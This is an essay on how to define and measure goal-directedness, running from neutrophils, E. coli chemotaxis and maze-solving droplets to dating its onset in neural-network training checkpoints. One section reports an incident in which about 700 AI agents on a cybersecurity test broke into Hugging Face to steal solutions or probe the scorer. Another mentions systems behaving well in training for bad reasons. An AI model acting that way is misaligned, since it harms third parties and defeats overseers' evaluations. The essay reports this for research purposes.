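# Criteria for minimal goal-directedness, from cells and plants to trained neural networks

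## What biologists mean by goal-directed, and why its first appearance in a network matters

In the broad sense common in biology, a system is goal-directed when it tends to reach a particular outcome from varied starting points and despite disturbances. Bacteria that swim toward food, migrating salmon and homing torpedoes all fit this definition. Biologists and philosophers have argued since the 1940s over whether the definition should require anything more. The question now also matters to researchers who train artificial neural networks, the software behind current AI systems, and want to know when in training a network begins to pursue a goal.

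In the 1950s, David Rogers of Vanderbilt University filmed an example of the behavior at issue through a microscope. In a smear of human blood with *Staphylococcus aureus* bacteria added, a neutrophil, a kind of white blood cell, crawls after a zigzagging bacterium, turns when it turns, and finally engulfs it. Stossel (1999), in *Neutrophil Chasing Bacteria*, notes that the cell ignores nearby red cells and platelets, though its front edge is stiff enough to push aside the red cells it bumps into. The cell is presumably following a chemical. Stossel suggests it could be an immune-system fragment called C5a or small peptides from the bacterium, but doesn't choose between them.

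Ball (2023), in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, finds it nearly impossible to watch the film without seeing a predator and its prey, and admits that this feels dangerously anthropomorphic. He also asks why people who accept that they have goals themselves should rule them out for simpler organisms. The film can't settle the matter because it shows only one cell in one chase. We can't tell from it whether the neutrophil would have crawled just as persistently toward a drop of the chemical with no bacterium in it.

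### Function, goal and purpose

A function is what something is for. As Tugby points out in *Teleology*, a knife has the function of cutting even if nobody ever cuts anything with it. Fewer things have goals. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, observes that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for but not what their goal is, because antlers don't do anything that could reach or miss an endpoint. A behaviour such as migration does, and its goal can also be attributed to the whole animal. If the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach warmer country, that is also the swallow's goal in flying south.

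A behaviour's function is usually also its goal. A bird's dance, for example, has both the function and the goal of attracting mates. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that the two can differ, using the example of freshwater plankton that change their depth over the day. Experiments with artificial lights can show that the plankton keep the light around them roughly constant, so constant light is the goal. Wright thought the function was to keep their oxygen supply steady, since oxygen normally varies with sunlight. Okasha accepts the distinction but notes that the benefit is more likely escape from predators. Light is here a *proxy cue*, a signal that usually accompanies a beneficial outcome and that the organism follows instead of the outcome.

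Okasha places a limit on the argument. If the behaviour brings about the goal and the goal brings about the benefit, then reaching the goal is itself advantageous and has as good a claim to be the function as the benefit does. A clean distinction between function and goal requires a cue that correlates with the benefit without causing it, so that an experimenter can separate the two.

Conscious purpose is an even stronger claim. Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, treats "goal-directed" as a strictly descriptive term and avoids "purpose" and "intention" for plants and most animal behaviour, because those words bring in human psychology. He kept "purposive" for behaviour that rests on planning, and in an interview gave the example of a pride of lions that splits into two groups to surround its prey. We can ask whether a neutrophil is goal-directed without assuming that it plans or has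 a conscious purpose.

Researchers use "goal-directed" and related words inconsistently. Psychologists who study animal learning often reserve "goal-directed" for actions caused by something like a belief and a desire, which is close to what Mayr called purposive. An insect flying toward a lamp does not meet that standard, although Mayr would have counted it as goal-directed. Engineers in the 1940s used "purposeful" broadly enough to include a torpedo. Some of the apparent disagreement about whether cells have goals is only a difference in how people use these words.

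### Watching the behaviour or looking at the mechanism

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, sort the classic definitions into behavioural and mechanistic ones. Behavioural definitions are based on what a system does. Gerd Sommerhoff (1950) required that a system modify its behaviour with respect to its target, and R. B. Braithwaite (1953) required that it move toward the goal under a variety of circumstances. Such definitions are attractive because they apply to anything observable, but this also makes them too broad, a fault philosophers call *overbreadth*. A ball released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, and returns there if flicked, so it meets these definitions, though hardly anyone would say it has a goal.

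The mechanistic approach concerns how a system reaches its goal. Its founding text, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), grew out of a wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy plane would be when the shell arrived. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the device was not a success, but it led the mathematician Norbert Wiener to think about systems that reduce the gap between where they are and where they are headed. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* made that gap central to its account of purpose. In negative feedback, signals from the goal correct the behaviour according to the size of the remaining error. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism works this way. A clock does not, because its orderly movement has no final condition to arrive at. A gun does not either, because although people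 use it to hit things, it fires just as well at random.

Classifying this paper as mechanistic is slightly odd. Rosenblueth and colleagues called their method "behavioristic" and defined it as the study of inputs and outputs without internal structure, and Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, groups them with Braithwaite as theorists of behaviour patterns. Both the mechanistic and behavioural classifications have some merit, because feedback is part of how a thing works, yet an observer can detect it without opening the thing up, by moving the target or blocking the signal and seeing whether the course changes.

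Ernest Nagel kept two behavioural marks of goal-directedness, *persistence*, the tendency to move back toward a goal after a disturbance, and *plasticity*, the tendency to reach the goal from different starting points. He added the condition that a system's parts must respond to one another, so that a change in one brings a correcting change in others. When the target ship turns, the angle of the sound reaching the torpedo shifts, and the mechanism moves the rudder to match. The human body keeps the water content of its blood near 90 percent by adjustments of the same general kind. The ball in the bowl has no such parts. Nagel also required that the quantities involved be independent of each other as far as physical law goes. Physical law alone determines the force that pulls the ball back from its position on the slope, whereas the angle of a sound affects a rudder only if somebody builds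 a link between them. Okasha fairly calls this requirement "somewhat obscure", but it does address the case of the ball.

Goals that are never reached cause trouble for both approaches. People have searched for the Holy Grail with no signal from it to correct their course, and a salmon may swim for a home stream that has dried up. Israel Scheffler, who raised this problem of the missing goal-object against feedback theories, also described a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat's posture would suit catching a bird as well, so a theory has to explain what makes a mouse the goal. An obvious solution is to define the goal by what the cat would do if a mouse or a bird appeared. Tugby argues that definitions built on such conditionals run into counterexamples or end up empty. The conditional may well fail as a definition, but it is a good basis for an experiment, since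 an experimenter can present the cat with a mouse.

### Programs and physical law

Mayr, an evolutionary biologist, instead classified processes by what brings them to their endpoints. He called a process *teleomatic* if physical law alone takes it there, as when a red-hot iron bar cools or a rock falls. He called a process *teleonomic* if a program guides it to its endpoint. His examples included a bacterium's movement into water with more oxygen and the formation of egg and sperm cells. The end of a rainstorm is therefore not a goal, because no program guides the rain toward it. The distinction also answers an old worry that talk of goals makes the future cause the present, because the program already exists when the process starts.

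Mayr used "program" to mean mainly instructions in the genes, though he allowed for "open" programs that learning can modify. He thought feedback only made the process more precise. He accepted the mechanical implication, writing in 1961 that an organism acting on its genetic code is "no more nor less purposive" than a suitably programmed computer (reproduced on the mailing list Darwin-L, 1993).

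Nagel objected that the knee reflex is programmed too, yet nobody thinks it pursues a goal. He also complained that observers judge goal-directedness without seeing the program. Okasha rightly dismisses this second complaint, since how people recognise a thing is separate from what makes it that thing. Okasha's own biological objection is stronger. Genes respond so much to their surroundings that describing the genome as issuing instructions is at best a metaphor. He would keep Mayr's idea of an inner state that represents the endpoint and helps bring it about, without requiring the representation to be conscious.

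That amendment is important for artificial networks. Even before training, stored numbers determine everything a network does, so the presence of something like a program can't mark when a goal first appears, but a representation of the goal might.

Okasha also takes seriously the possibility that goal-directedness is not a real phenomenon. The processes usually cited as examples, such as a tadpole's metamorphosis, tissue repair and foraging, have quite different explanations, and psychologists have found that people see purpose where there is none from an early age. Nagel was less sure than his definitions suggest. In a passage quoted in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, he notes that people before Newton took falling bodies and rising smoke to be goal-directed, and he leaves open whether the modern distinction always has an objective basis. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025),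 in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, find the same split between behavioural and mechanistic methods in AI research and conclude that neither can measure goal-directedness objectively. This may go too far, since whether a cell changes course when the source of a chemical moves does not depend on who is watching. It is much more plausible that the observer decides which of several outcomes counts as *the* goal.

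### What happens when a network trains

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. It takes in numbers that represent a sentence, a picture or a robot's sensor readings. Layers of simple units multiply these numbers by the weights, add them up and pass the results along until the last layer outputs other numbers. The weights start out random. Training means repeatedly running the network on examples, scoring its output, and adjusting all the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. No programmer writes a goal into the weights, and nobody can see one by inspecting them.

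A *policy* is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into actions. The neutrophil has one, whatever chemistry produces it. In a network that controls a robot, the weights determine the policy, and training changes the policy by changing the weights. In *reinforcement learning*, the network acts, a scoring procedure returns a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely in future. Language models are usually trained in two phases. During *pretraining*, they learn to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of writing. *Post-training* then shapes the result into an assistant or an agent, using example answers and reinforcement learning. Developers save copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, during training.

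A network's goal can differ from what it was rewarded for, though the two are easily confused. Suppose a simulated robot is rewarded for reaching a charger that always stands under a lamp. Training strengthens whatever gets the robot to the charger, and going to the lamp works every time. The trainers may end up with a robot that seeks lamps instead of chargers, and they can't tell from its score until someone moves the lamp away from the charger. Wright's plankton are in much the same position, with evolution in place of the trainers.

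Using checkpoints, researchers can repeat one test on a complete series of a network's ancestors, whereas biologists studying the neutrophil have no such series. Even a robot with random weights will bump into the charger now and then. The rate at which this happens is the *null baseline*, the score of a system without any goal in the same setting. The *onset* of goal-directedness is the stretch of training in which a chosen measure first rises reliably above this baseline. Researchers can also look for the onset across models of increasing size.

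### Why anyone wants to date the onset

A system that pursues an outcome may do so in ways its makers did not foresee, or may pursue an outcome they did not intend. Wiener and Rosenblueth noted in 1950 that a weapon could be organised, against its designer's wishes, to kill innocent people. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported that they did it to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the independent evaluator METR inferred from the agents' messages and recorded reasoning that their main motive was instead to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

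The Decoder reports that METR also wants investigations of such incidents to examine how the "motives" arose from training and deployment. That depends partly on knowing when they first appeared. If a tendency is absent from one checkpoint and present in a later one, investigators can look for its cause in the examples and rewards used between the two, and developers could return to the earlier checkpoint and train it differently.

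Adam Shimi and Richard Ngo, two AI safety researchers, disagreed about where to begin studying goal-directedness in AI. Shimi wanted to start with a definition that researchers could check by examining a finished system's internals and that would predict its behaviour. Training would then serve as evidence about which degrees of goal-directedness are likely. Ngo wanted to start with training. He argued that human-level AI did not yet exist to be examined, so any forecast about its goals had to be a forecast about how goals emerge. He also argued that observed behaviour might be misleading, because a system could behave well during training for bad reasons, and that anyone who found a dangerously goal-directed system would need to know what had produced it to avoid producing another.

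Shimi fully accepted the last point. On deception, he replied that his definition was never meant to rest on behaviour alone. He summed up their remaining difference as whether to start from a definition or from training. Ngo answered that each approach was incomplete by itself. He described starting with a tentative definition, testing it on examples and counterexamples, and adjusting it, preferably using systems that somebody could build. Biologists and philosophers have worked in roughly this way since the ball in the bowl exposed a problem with behavioural definitions.

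Shimi's order has an advantage, though, for finding when goal-directedness first appears in a network. If "goal-directed" meant "the sort of thing this kind of training produces", no measurement on a checkpoint could show that the training had failed to produce it. The test has to work on a network whose history the tester does not know, just as a biologist can test a neutrophil without knowing how neutrophils evolved.

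## Persistence and plasticity measured from behaviour

A test for systems of unknown history has to rely either on what the system does or on what is inside it. In 2020, Lee and McShea used behaviour, turning Nagel's two marks of goal-directedness, persistence and plasticity, into numbers that anyone can compute from recorded tracks of bacteria, migrating birds or robots. They wanted to postpone the search for a definition and measure systems that most people already call goal-directed.

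### Counting moves toward the goal

To measure persistence, an observer cuts a track into moves and counts how many of them end nearer to the goal than they began. G is the number of these good moves and N the number of all moves. The share G/N needs a null baseline, so Lee and McShea subtract R, the share of good moves that random movement would produce in the same place, and divide by the largest excess over R that is possible:

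P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

A random mover scores 0 on average, and an entity that never moves away from the goal scores 1. On an open line, half of all random moves are good, so R is 0.5 and the formula simplifies to 2G/N − 1.

This formula doesn't include a disturbance, although persistence is supposed to involve recovering from one. Lee and McShea reason that a disturbance simply moves the entity to a new place, and that it matters only whether the entity heads for the goal from there.

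R depends on the surroundings. Lee and McShea illustrate this with a 6 × 6 grid on which an entity can step only to a neighbouring point. The last column below shows what P would be if half of the recorded moves were good.

| Position | Possible moves | Good moves among them | R | P if G/N = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid, in line with the goal | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| On an edge, in line with the goal | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
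| Open grid, diagonal to the goal | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| In a corner, diagonal to the goal | 2 | 2 | 1 | undefined |

In the corner, both moves lead toward the goal, so a random mover and a perfect seeker behave alike and the formula divides zero by zero. A similar problem arises in round dishes, where bacteria near the rim tend to swim inward whether or not the food at the centre attracts them, because the wall limits the directions they can take. Lee and McShea's remedy is to divide the space into regions within which conditions are similar and compute P separately for each.

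### Comparing the path with the distance

Nagel's question about plasticity was whether a system can reach its goal from various starting points. Lee and McShea found that this separates nothing in simple cases, because on an unbounded line or plane even a random walk gets everywhere eventually. They ask instead how much longer the path becomes as the start moves further away. The observer groups the tracks by starting distance, takes the median path length in each group, and fits a straight line through the origin. If S is the slope of that line, plasticity is

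Q = 1/S

A system that always goes straight to the goal has a slope of 1 and a plasticity of 1. One that travels 20 cm to a goal 10 cm away, and 40 cm to a goal 20 cm away, has a slope of 2 and a plasticity of 0.5.

The same behaviour can score high on one measure and low on the other. Lee and McShea imagine a person who pursues a goal in fine zigzags, nearly all of which bring him slightly closer. His persistence is high, but his plasticity is low because his path is very long. Another person mostly takes tiny random steps and only rarely makes a well-aimed dash, so her persistence is low and her plasticity is high.

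Unlike P, Q has no null baseline. Lee and McShea attribute this to random walks having no stable relation between starting distance and path length. This is true of the mean path length, which is infinite on an unbounded line, but they use medians. The median path length of a random walk on a line roughly quadruples when the starting distance doubles. Researchers could therefore compute a baseline for Q, and Lee and McShea's first experiment suggests that one is needed.

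### A bacterium in a channel and a finger on a warm plate

The bacterial data came from Remy Colin and Victor Sourjik at the Max Planck Institute for Terrestrial Microbiology. *E. coli* swam in a narrow channel between a reservoir with no attractant and one rich in it, so the concentration rose steadily toward the rich one. The bacterium swims in straight runs broken by random turns, and its runs last longer when the concentration is rising. *E. coli* can't metabolise the attractant, MeAsp, so the "goal" in this experiment was a proxy cue rather than food.

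Lee and McShea recorded each bacterium's position along the channel every half second, discarded tracks shorter than two seconds, and divided the channel into bands. In a typical band near the middle, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (52.3 percent) went up the gradient, which gives a persistence of 0.045 with R at 0.5. Persistence was between about 0.03 and 0.05 in every band except the two at the ends, where it was roughly 0 and 0.16. Lee and McShea attributed these two values to tracks cut short at the edge of the camera's view.

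A persistence of 0.04 is tiny, but it looks real, because P was above zero in all nine inner bands on each of the three days of filming. The exact value means less, because it depends on the half-second sampling interval. Steady drift adds up faster than random wandering, so for a weak bias like this one, P should roughly double if the observer samples every two seconds instead.

To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea drew an imaginary goal line across the channel and used only the tracks that reached it. With the line at position 300, the slope was 1.40, which gives a plasticity of 0.714. With the line at position 100, where the attractant is more concentrated, the slope was 1.99 and the plasticity 0.502. The lines were arbitrary, and nothing suggests that bacteria treat either one as a destination.

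I'm more worried about the selection of successful tracks, or would be if the scores were meant as final. 

Filming time was limited, so bacteria that wandered too long before reaching the line dropped out of the data, and more dropped out the further away they had started. Lee and McShea acknowledge this but see no reason to expect a systematic error in the slope, since medians resist outliers. That seems too optimistic. Suppose a hypothetical walker steps left or right at random, with no goal, and is filmed for ten steps. Among the walks that reach the goal in that time, the median path is 4 steps from a distance of 2, 6 steps from 4, 8 from 6 and 10 from 8. The fitted line through the origin has a slope of 1.33, which gives the walker a plasticity of 0.75, slightly higher than the bacterium's. A longer film would lower this value. The bacterial values may still be valid, but nobody can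 interpret them without applying the same filter to random tracks.

The second demonstration used one person and a metal plate marked with a 17 × 9 grid. In each of 40 trials, Lee and McShea hid a heat source under a different part of the plate, and the subject moved a finger along the grid lines from the centre until he found it. At distances of up to 12 grid units (about 30 cm) from the source, persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. The subject first felt the heat at about 4 units on average, and his persistence was clearly higher within that distance.

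His persistence still averaged above zero beyond it, where he had no signal from the goal. He could see the edges of the plate and searched systematically, turning back toward ground he hadn't covered, which took him nearer to the source more often than random movement would. R corrected for his inability to cross the edges but not for his tendency to avoid them.

His plasticity was 0.176, from a slope of 5.67. Part of the shortfall arises because Lee and McShea measured the starting distance in a straight line but the path in grid steps, so even a perfect searcher would travel 1.41 times the straight-line distance to reach a source on the diagonal.

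The person scored higher than the bacterium on persistence and lower on plasticity, but Lee and McShea refuse to rank them. They argue that goal-directedness, like evolutionary fitness, depends on both the organism and its environment. A human in the bacterium's attractant solution, for example, would be at risk of drowning. A fair comparison would need set-ups that matched in the respects relevant to each species, which would be hard to design. They are right, but this weakens one of their own conclusions. They cite the opposite patterns in the two experiments as evidence that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, and that inference relies on the comparison they reject. The example of the zigzagger and the dawdler supports partial independence better than the data do.

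### The ball in honey and the droplet in the maze

Lee and McShea intended their measures for systems already accepted as goal-directed. Used as a criterion for admitting new systems, the measures would admit far too many. If the bowl is full of honey, a ball released anywhere on its side creeps straight to the bottom, its supposed goal. Every move brings the ball closer, so it scores 1 on both persistence and plasticity. In an empty bowl, the ball rolls through the bottom and up the other side, so about half its moves take it away from the bottom and its persistence is near 0. The honey raises the ball's persistence score, but nobody thinks it gives the ball a goal. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs with a pendulum returning to rest. The pendulum would score low on persistence only because it swings past its resting point.

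Oil droplets are harder to dismiss because their behaviour looks clever. In *Maze Solving by Chemotactic Droplets*, Lagzi, Soh and colleagues (2010) put a source of acid at one exit of a maze and found that droplets travelled to it by the shortest path. The maze was about 16 mm square and held an alkaline solution, according to *Physical maze solvers. All twelve prototypes implement 1961 Lee algorithm* (2016). Within 40 seconds the acidity varied along the channels, most steeply along the shortest route. This made the surface tension uneven around a one-microlitre droplet containing a weak acid, and the resulting flows drove the droplet along that route.

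Jin, Krüger and Maaß (2016), in *Chemotaxis and auto-chemotaxis of self-propelling artificial droplet swimmers*, included the control needed for a null baseline. Their droplets, less than a tenth of a millimetre across, swim toward higher concentrations of surfactant, a soap-like substance. In one run the researchers placed solid surfactant at the exit of a maze, and in the other they kept the concentration uniform. The shortest path was 6 mm. Here, too, the averages include only successful swimmers, which travelled 9.2 mm with the gradient and 15.5 mm without it. Dividing the shortest path by these averages gives scores of 0.65 and 0.39, so droplets without a gradient still score about 60% as high as those with one.

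*Automated decision-making by chemical echolocation in active droplets* (Mukhopadhyay, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment, in which the exit gave off no signal. The droplets were about 4 mm wide and released a polymer that they moved away from. The polymer built up in dead ends and so drove the droplets out of them. Sixty droplets went through a maze with 17 junctions, and on average about 80 percent took the correct branch at the first attempt. If each junction counts as one move and R is 0.5, persistence is 0.6. Any cut-off low enough to admit *E. coli*, as measured, would therefore also admit the droplet. This doesn't make the droplet more goal-directed than *E. coli*, because a junction isn't comparable to half a second of swimming.

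The experiment also leaves the droplet's goal unclear. The mechanism only moves the droplet away from its own polymer, and would presumably take it to any other opening just as well, although an observer who knows the maze sees it head for the exit.

### Replies to overbreadth

McShea himself counts the ball as goal-directed. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) hold that a system is goal-directed when a larger "field" guides a smaller thing inside it, as a food gradient guides a bacterium and gravity guides the ball. Hurricanes also qualify. For McShea and Babcock, a beetle and a ball differ in their degree of goal-directedness, which they judge by counting levels of nesting. The ball is a solid object with no relevant structure inside, whereas a dung beetle steering by the Milky Way contains many systems within systems.

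Treating the property as a matter of degree is sensible, but this scale differs from the one in the 2020 paper. The ball in honey, for example, has perfect persistence and plasticity but the lowest possible nesting. It is also unclear what the new scale measures, because in *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) use the number and depth of fields inside a system to grade its agency, which they distinguish from goal-directedness. *Living systems are targeted* (2025) objects more broadly that field theory models every system, living or not, on an artefact. Counting levels would be little help for a neural network, because its layers are all in place before training starts.

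Another reply is to correct for passive forces. Lee and McShea's R can include forces as well as walls. If R includes gravity, even an aimless ball in honey moves downhill every time, so R is 1 and persistence is undefined, as in the corner of the grid. But this correction requires deciding which forces to include. If R includes the chemical gradient, the droplet's score disappears, but so does the bacterium's. Lee and McShea say that the choice depends on what the observer wants to study, so the formula doesn't determine it.

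A control experiment works better. A killed bacterium would drift at random in the channel, so R stays at 0.5 and the living bacterium's score stays at 0.04. The ball is already inert, so it retains no score. The droplet keeps its score if the control is a plastic bead, but loses it if the control is another droplet with the same chemistry.

The remaining option is to add a requirement about the mechanism, as Nagel did. In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen (2022) interprets a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor, meaning a condition that a system settles into from many starting points and can maintain only with a continuing supply of energy. A ball at rest doesn't meet this criterion because it needs no energy to stay where it is. Many maze-solving droplets probably don't meet it either. In *Droplets*, Hanczyc (2014) compares the kind that merely follows an external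 gradient to a ball rolling down a hill, since it moves to the lowest energy state available and stops.

*Self-preserving mechanisms in motile oil droplets* describes other droplets that carry their own fuel and tend to move toward conditions in which their chemical reaction runs faster. They would pass Heylighen's test while the fuel lasts, and a hurricane over warm water probably would too. The condition therefore excludes the ball but still admits many things that few people would say have goals. It also can't distinguish one checkpoint of a network from another, because the computer draws power whether the weights are trained or random.

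Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, set a stricter criterion. A system must initiate an action in relation to a goal, adjust it along the way, and end it meaningfully, for instance by registering success or giving up coherently. A droplet that stops because the gradient has run out hasn't registered anything, and it isn't clear that a bacterium does any better. Testers should therefore watch what a system does after it reaches its goal, and when reaching it becomes impossible.

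### The same count on a network in training

Lee and McShea suggested using their measures to compare successive generations of floor-sweeping robots. Checkpoints of a neural network are even better suited to this kind of comparison, because testers can run each one in exactly the same surroundings. The objection to ranking a bacterium against a person therefore doesn't apply to them.

The numbers in this example are invented. A network controls an agent in a grid-world, a simulated board on which the agent moves one square at a time. Training rewards it for reaching a marked square. If R is 0.5, and 51, 70 and 95 percent of the agent's moves are good at three successive checkpoints, then persistence is (0.51 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.02 at the first checkpoint, 0.40 at the second and 0.90 at the third.

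Whether the onset comes before or after the first checkpoint depends partly on how many moves are tested. If the moves are independent, the standard error of P here is about 1/√N, where N is the number of moves. A score of 0.02 could easily be due to chance with 1,000 moves, when the standard error is 0.03, but it begins to look like a real bias with 10,000 moves, when the standard error is 0.01.

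Testers would also have to recompute R at each checkpoint, because a network that behaves differently visits different squares. If the 70 percent had come entirely from squares in line with the goal, where R is 0.25, persistence would be 0.60 instead of 0.40. A rise in P need not mean that the network has begun to pursue the marked square, since it may only have learned to stay away from the walls. Testers can check this by computing persistence toward other squares that never carried a reward. If those scores rise just as much, the network has learned about the board in general rather than about the target.

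Keeping the target in one place would cause a different error, because a network that has learned only to go up and to the right would do very well on any board with the marked square in the top right corner. So testers need to move the square and start the agent in places it would not normally reach. Lee and McShea's argument that a disturbance merely puts the entity in a different place works only if the observer has sampled moves from that place.

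Someone still has to name the goal before counting can start. If a robot's charger stands under a lamp, the robot's persistence toward the charger equals its persistence toward the lamp. Other measures, such as the one MacDermott, Fox and colleagues define in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), can search a whole class of candidate goals. Lee and McShea also decline to set a cut-off. We don't need one to date when a bias toward the marked square begins, since the score only has to rise reliably above the baseline. But we would need a cut-off or some further condition to say that the network has a goal at 0.40 and had none at 0.02. The example of the ball in honey suggests that no cut-off on persistence alone would be enough.

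## Steering by feedback in bacteria, crawling cells and climbing plants

No cut-off on persistence excludes the ball in honey, so an obvious next step is to ask how a system reaches its goal. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow required that signals from the goal correct the behaviour along the way. The chemistry of *E. coli* is known in enough detail to check whether the bacterium meets this requirement. It has a feedback loop, but the loop does not hold its distance to food steady.

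### From receptor to motor

*E. coli* swims by rotating several long filaments called flagella. When they all turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a run of about a second. When some of the flagella reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new, largely random direction. Although the bacterium can't steer toward anything, it tumbles less often while conditions are improving, so its runs in good directions last longer.

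Receptors at the cell surface bind the attractant. An enzyme attached to the receptors, CheA, adds phosphate groups to a small protein, CheY, which then diffuses to the motors and makes them reverse. Bound attractant makes CheA less active, so less CheY carries phosphate and the cell keeps running.

With only this pathway, the cell would respond to the amount of attractant instead of changes in it. In rich surroundings it would hardly tumble, even while swimming the wrong way. A slower process, methylation of the receptors, prevents this. The enzyme CheR adds methyl groups to the receptors, which makes CheA more active again, and the enzyme CheB removes them. Methylation lags a few seconds behind the concentration outside, so it works as a short-term memory. When the receptors bind more attractant than their methylation offsets, the concentration has recently risen, and the cell continues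 its run.

### Why the tumbling rate comes back

When experimenters add attractant evenly throughout the liquid, the bacteria tumble less at first and then return to their original rate. That rate does not depend on how much attractant is present, as *Complete characterization of robust perfect adaptation in biochemical reaction networks* (2023) notes. Biologists call this exact adaptation. A simple model reproduces it. Let A be the activity of the receptor complexes and m their average methylation. CheR adds methyl groups at a constant rate k_R, and CheB removes them only from active receptors, at a rate k_B·A:

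dm/dt = k_R − k_B·A

Methylation, m, stops changing when the two terms are equal, at A = k_R/k_B. This value doesn't depend on the concentration of attractant. A change in concentration shifts A through binding, and m then changes until A returns to k_R/k_B.

Suppose k_R is 0.01 and k_B is 0.03 per second (invented values), so that A settles at one third. Adding attractant lowers A to 0.10. Methylation then rises at 0.01 − 0.003 = 0.007 per second, which raises A. The rise in methylation slows to 0.0025 per second when A reaches 0.25 and stops when A reaches one third. If the attractant is washed out and A jumps to 0.80, methylation falls, at first by 0.014 per second, then more slowly until A returns to one third.

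The same equation shows what methylation records. Writing A* for k_R/k_B and adding up the changes over time gives

m(t) = m(0) + k_B ∫ (A* − A) dt

so methylation is a running total of how far activity has been from its resting value. Engineers call this arrangement integral feedback. A controller that reacts only to the present error usually settles slightly off target, because it needs some remaining error to keep it pushing. A running total can stay high after the error has gone.

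Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler proposed the mechanism behind this model in 1997. Unlike a rival model published the same year by Spiro, Parkinson and Othmer, it does not need finely tuned rates. Van Oudenaarden (2004), in *Modeling Escherichia coli chemotaxis*, reduces both models to a few receptor states. In the Spiro model, for adaptation to be exact, the share of highly methylated receptors has to follow one particular curve as the attractant increases, and small changes in the rate constants move it off that curve. In the Barkai–Leibler model, adaptation is exact whatever the values of the rate constants, provided that CheR works at a constant rate, CheB acts only on active receptors, and attractant does not affect CheB directly.

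The two models therefore make different predictions for a cell with abnormal amounts of the proteins. Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) varied those amounts in living bacteria. Resting behaviour and adaptation time changed a great deal, but the precision of adaptation did not. The equation predicts this result because extra CheR raises k_R, and with it the resting value k_R/k_B, but the cell still returns to that value.

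Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, then showed that the Barkai–Leibler model contains integral feedback. They also argued that a system needs some form of it to keep adapting perfectly when its parts vary. This result helps in inferring mechanism from behaviour. If a system keeps returning exactly to one value after lasting disturbances, even when its components change, something inside it is probably keeping a running total of its deviations from that value.

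Adaptation in real cells is only approximately exact. *Chemotactic response and adaptation dynamics in Escherichia coli* (2010) compared models with recorded responses to the attractant MeAsp and found that a model with imprecise adaptation fitted the time courses far better than one with precise adaptation. In the better-fitting model, the rates at which the enzymes add and remove methyl groups also depend on how many are already attached. Alon's result still holds, but "exact" describes the idealised network better than the real cell.

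The feedback loop inside *E. coli* holds receptor activity, and with it the tumbling rate, near a fixed value. A second loop runs through the water, because swimming changes the concentration at the receptors, and this loop carries the cell toward food. But the bacterium receives no signal of how far away the food is, so it can't correct its course by the size of the remaining error, as a torpedo does. In a uniform solution it tumbles just as often whether food is plentiful or scarce, so it has no internal condition that corresponds to having arrived. On a strict reading of the 1943 definition, its goal is a steady tumbling rate. Food counts as a goal only on a looser reading that accepts "better or worse than a few seconds ago" as a signal from the goal.

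### Cells that make their own gradient

Crawling cells such as neutrophils and the soil amoeba *Dictyostelium* compare the concentration of attractant at their front and rear. They can detect a difference as small as about 1 percent, which limits how far a fixed gradient can guide them. If the gradient is longer than about 0.5 to 1 millimetre, parts of it are either too shallow to detect or so concentrated that they saturate the receptors.

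Tweedy, Thomason and colleagues (2020), in *Seeing around corners*, showed how cells get past this limit. They put *Dictyostelium* in mazes filled evenly with the attractant cAMP, so nothing initially indicated the way out. The cells break down the cAMP around them with an enzyme on their surface, more diffuses in from ahead, and they crawl up the resulting gradient. Dead ends hold a limited supply, which drains toward the approaching cells, while the correct path leads to a large reservoir. A short dead end may be nearly empty before any cell reaches the junction, and cells then avoid it without entering it.

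In the simulations, fewer than 10 percent of cells entered dead ends shorter than 250 micrometres, while 40 percent entered those longer than 600 micrometres. The time the attractant takes to drain from a dead end grows with the square of the dead end's length, so draining takes nearly six times as long at 600 micrometres as at 250. Real cells behaved much as the model predicted, and their later decisions were better than their early ones because the attractant had had longer to drain. Mouse pancreatic cancer cells, which follow a different attractant, showed the same pattern, though they took about two days to get through mazes that *Dictyostelium* solved in two hours.

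Two controls make the explanation convincing. The researchers used mutant amoebae that can't produce cAMP, which ruled out the cells using it to signal to one another. They also replaced cAMP with a version that resists breakdown, and the cells made almost no progress. Because this second control removes the feedback loop but leaves the maze and the cells' ability to crawl unchanged, it tests steering by feedback far better than watching cells succeed does.

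Cells in the mazes also use the rate at which attractant arrives as a proxy for the large reservoir. Tweedy and colleagues built sixteen designs in which one branch of a junction led to the reservoir and the other to a dead end with a small well of attractant. When the well was close to the junction and the junction close to the start, most cells went the wrong way, a result the researchers call a chemotactic mirage. In intermediate designs, some cells turned back. Cells can be misled because attractant arrives faster from a small source nearby than from a large one further away. The researchers could predict in which mazes this cue would lead cells away from the reservoir.

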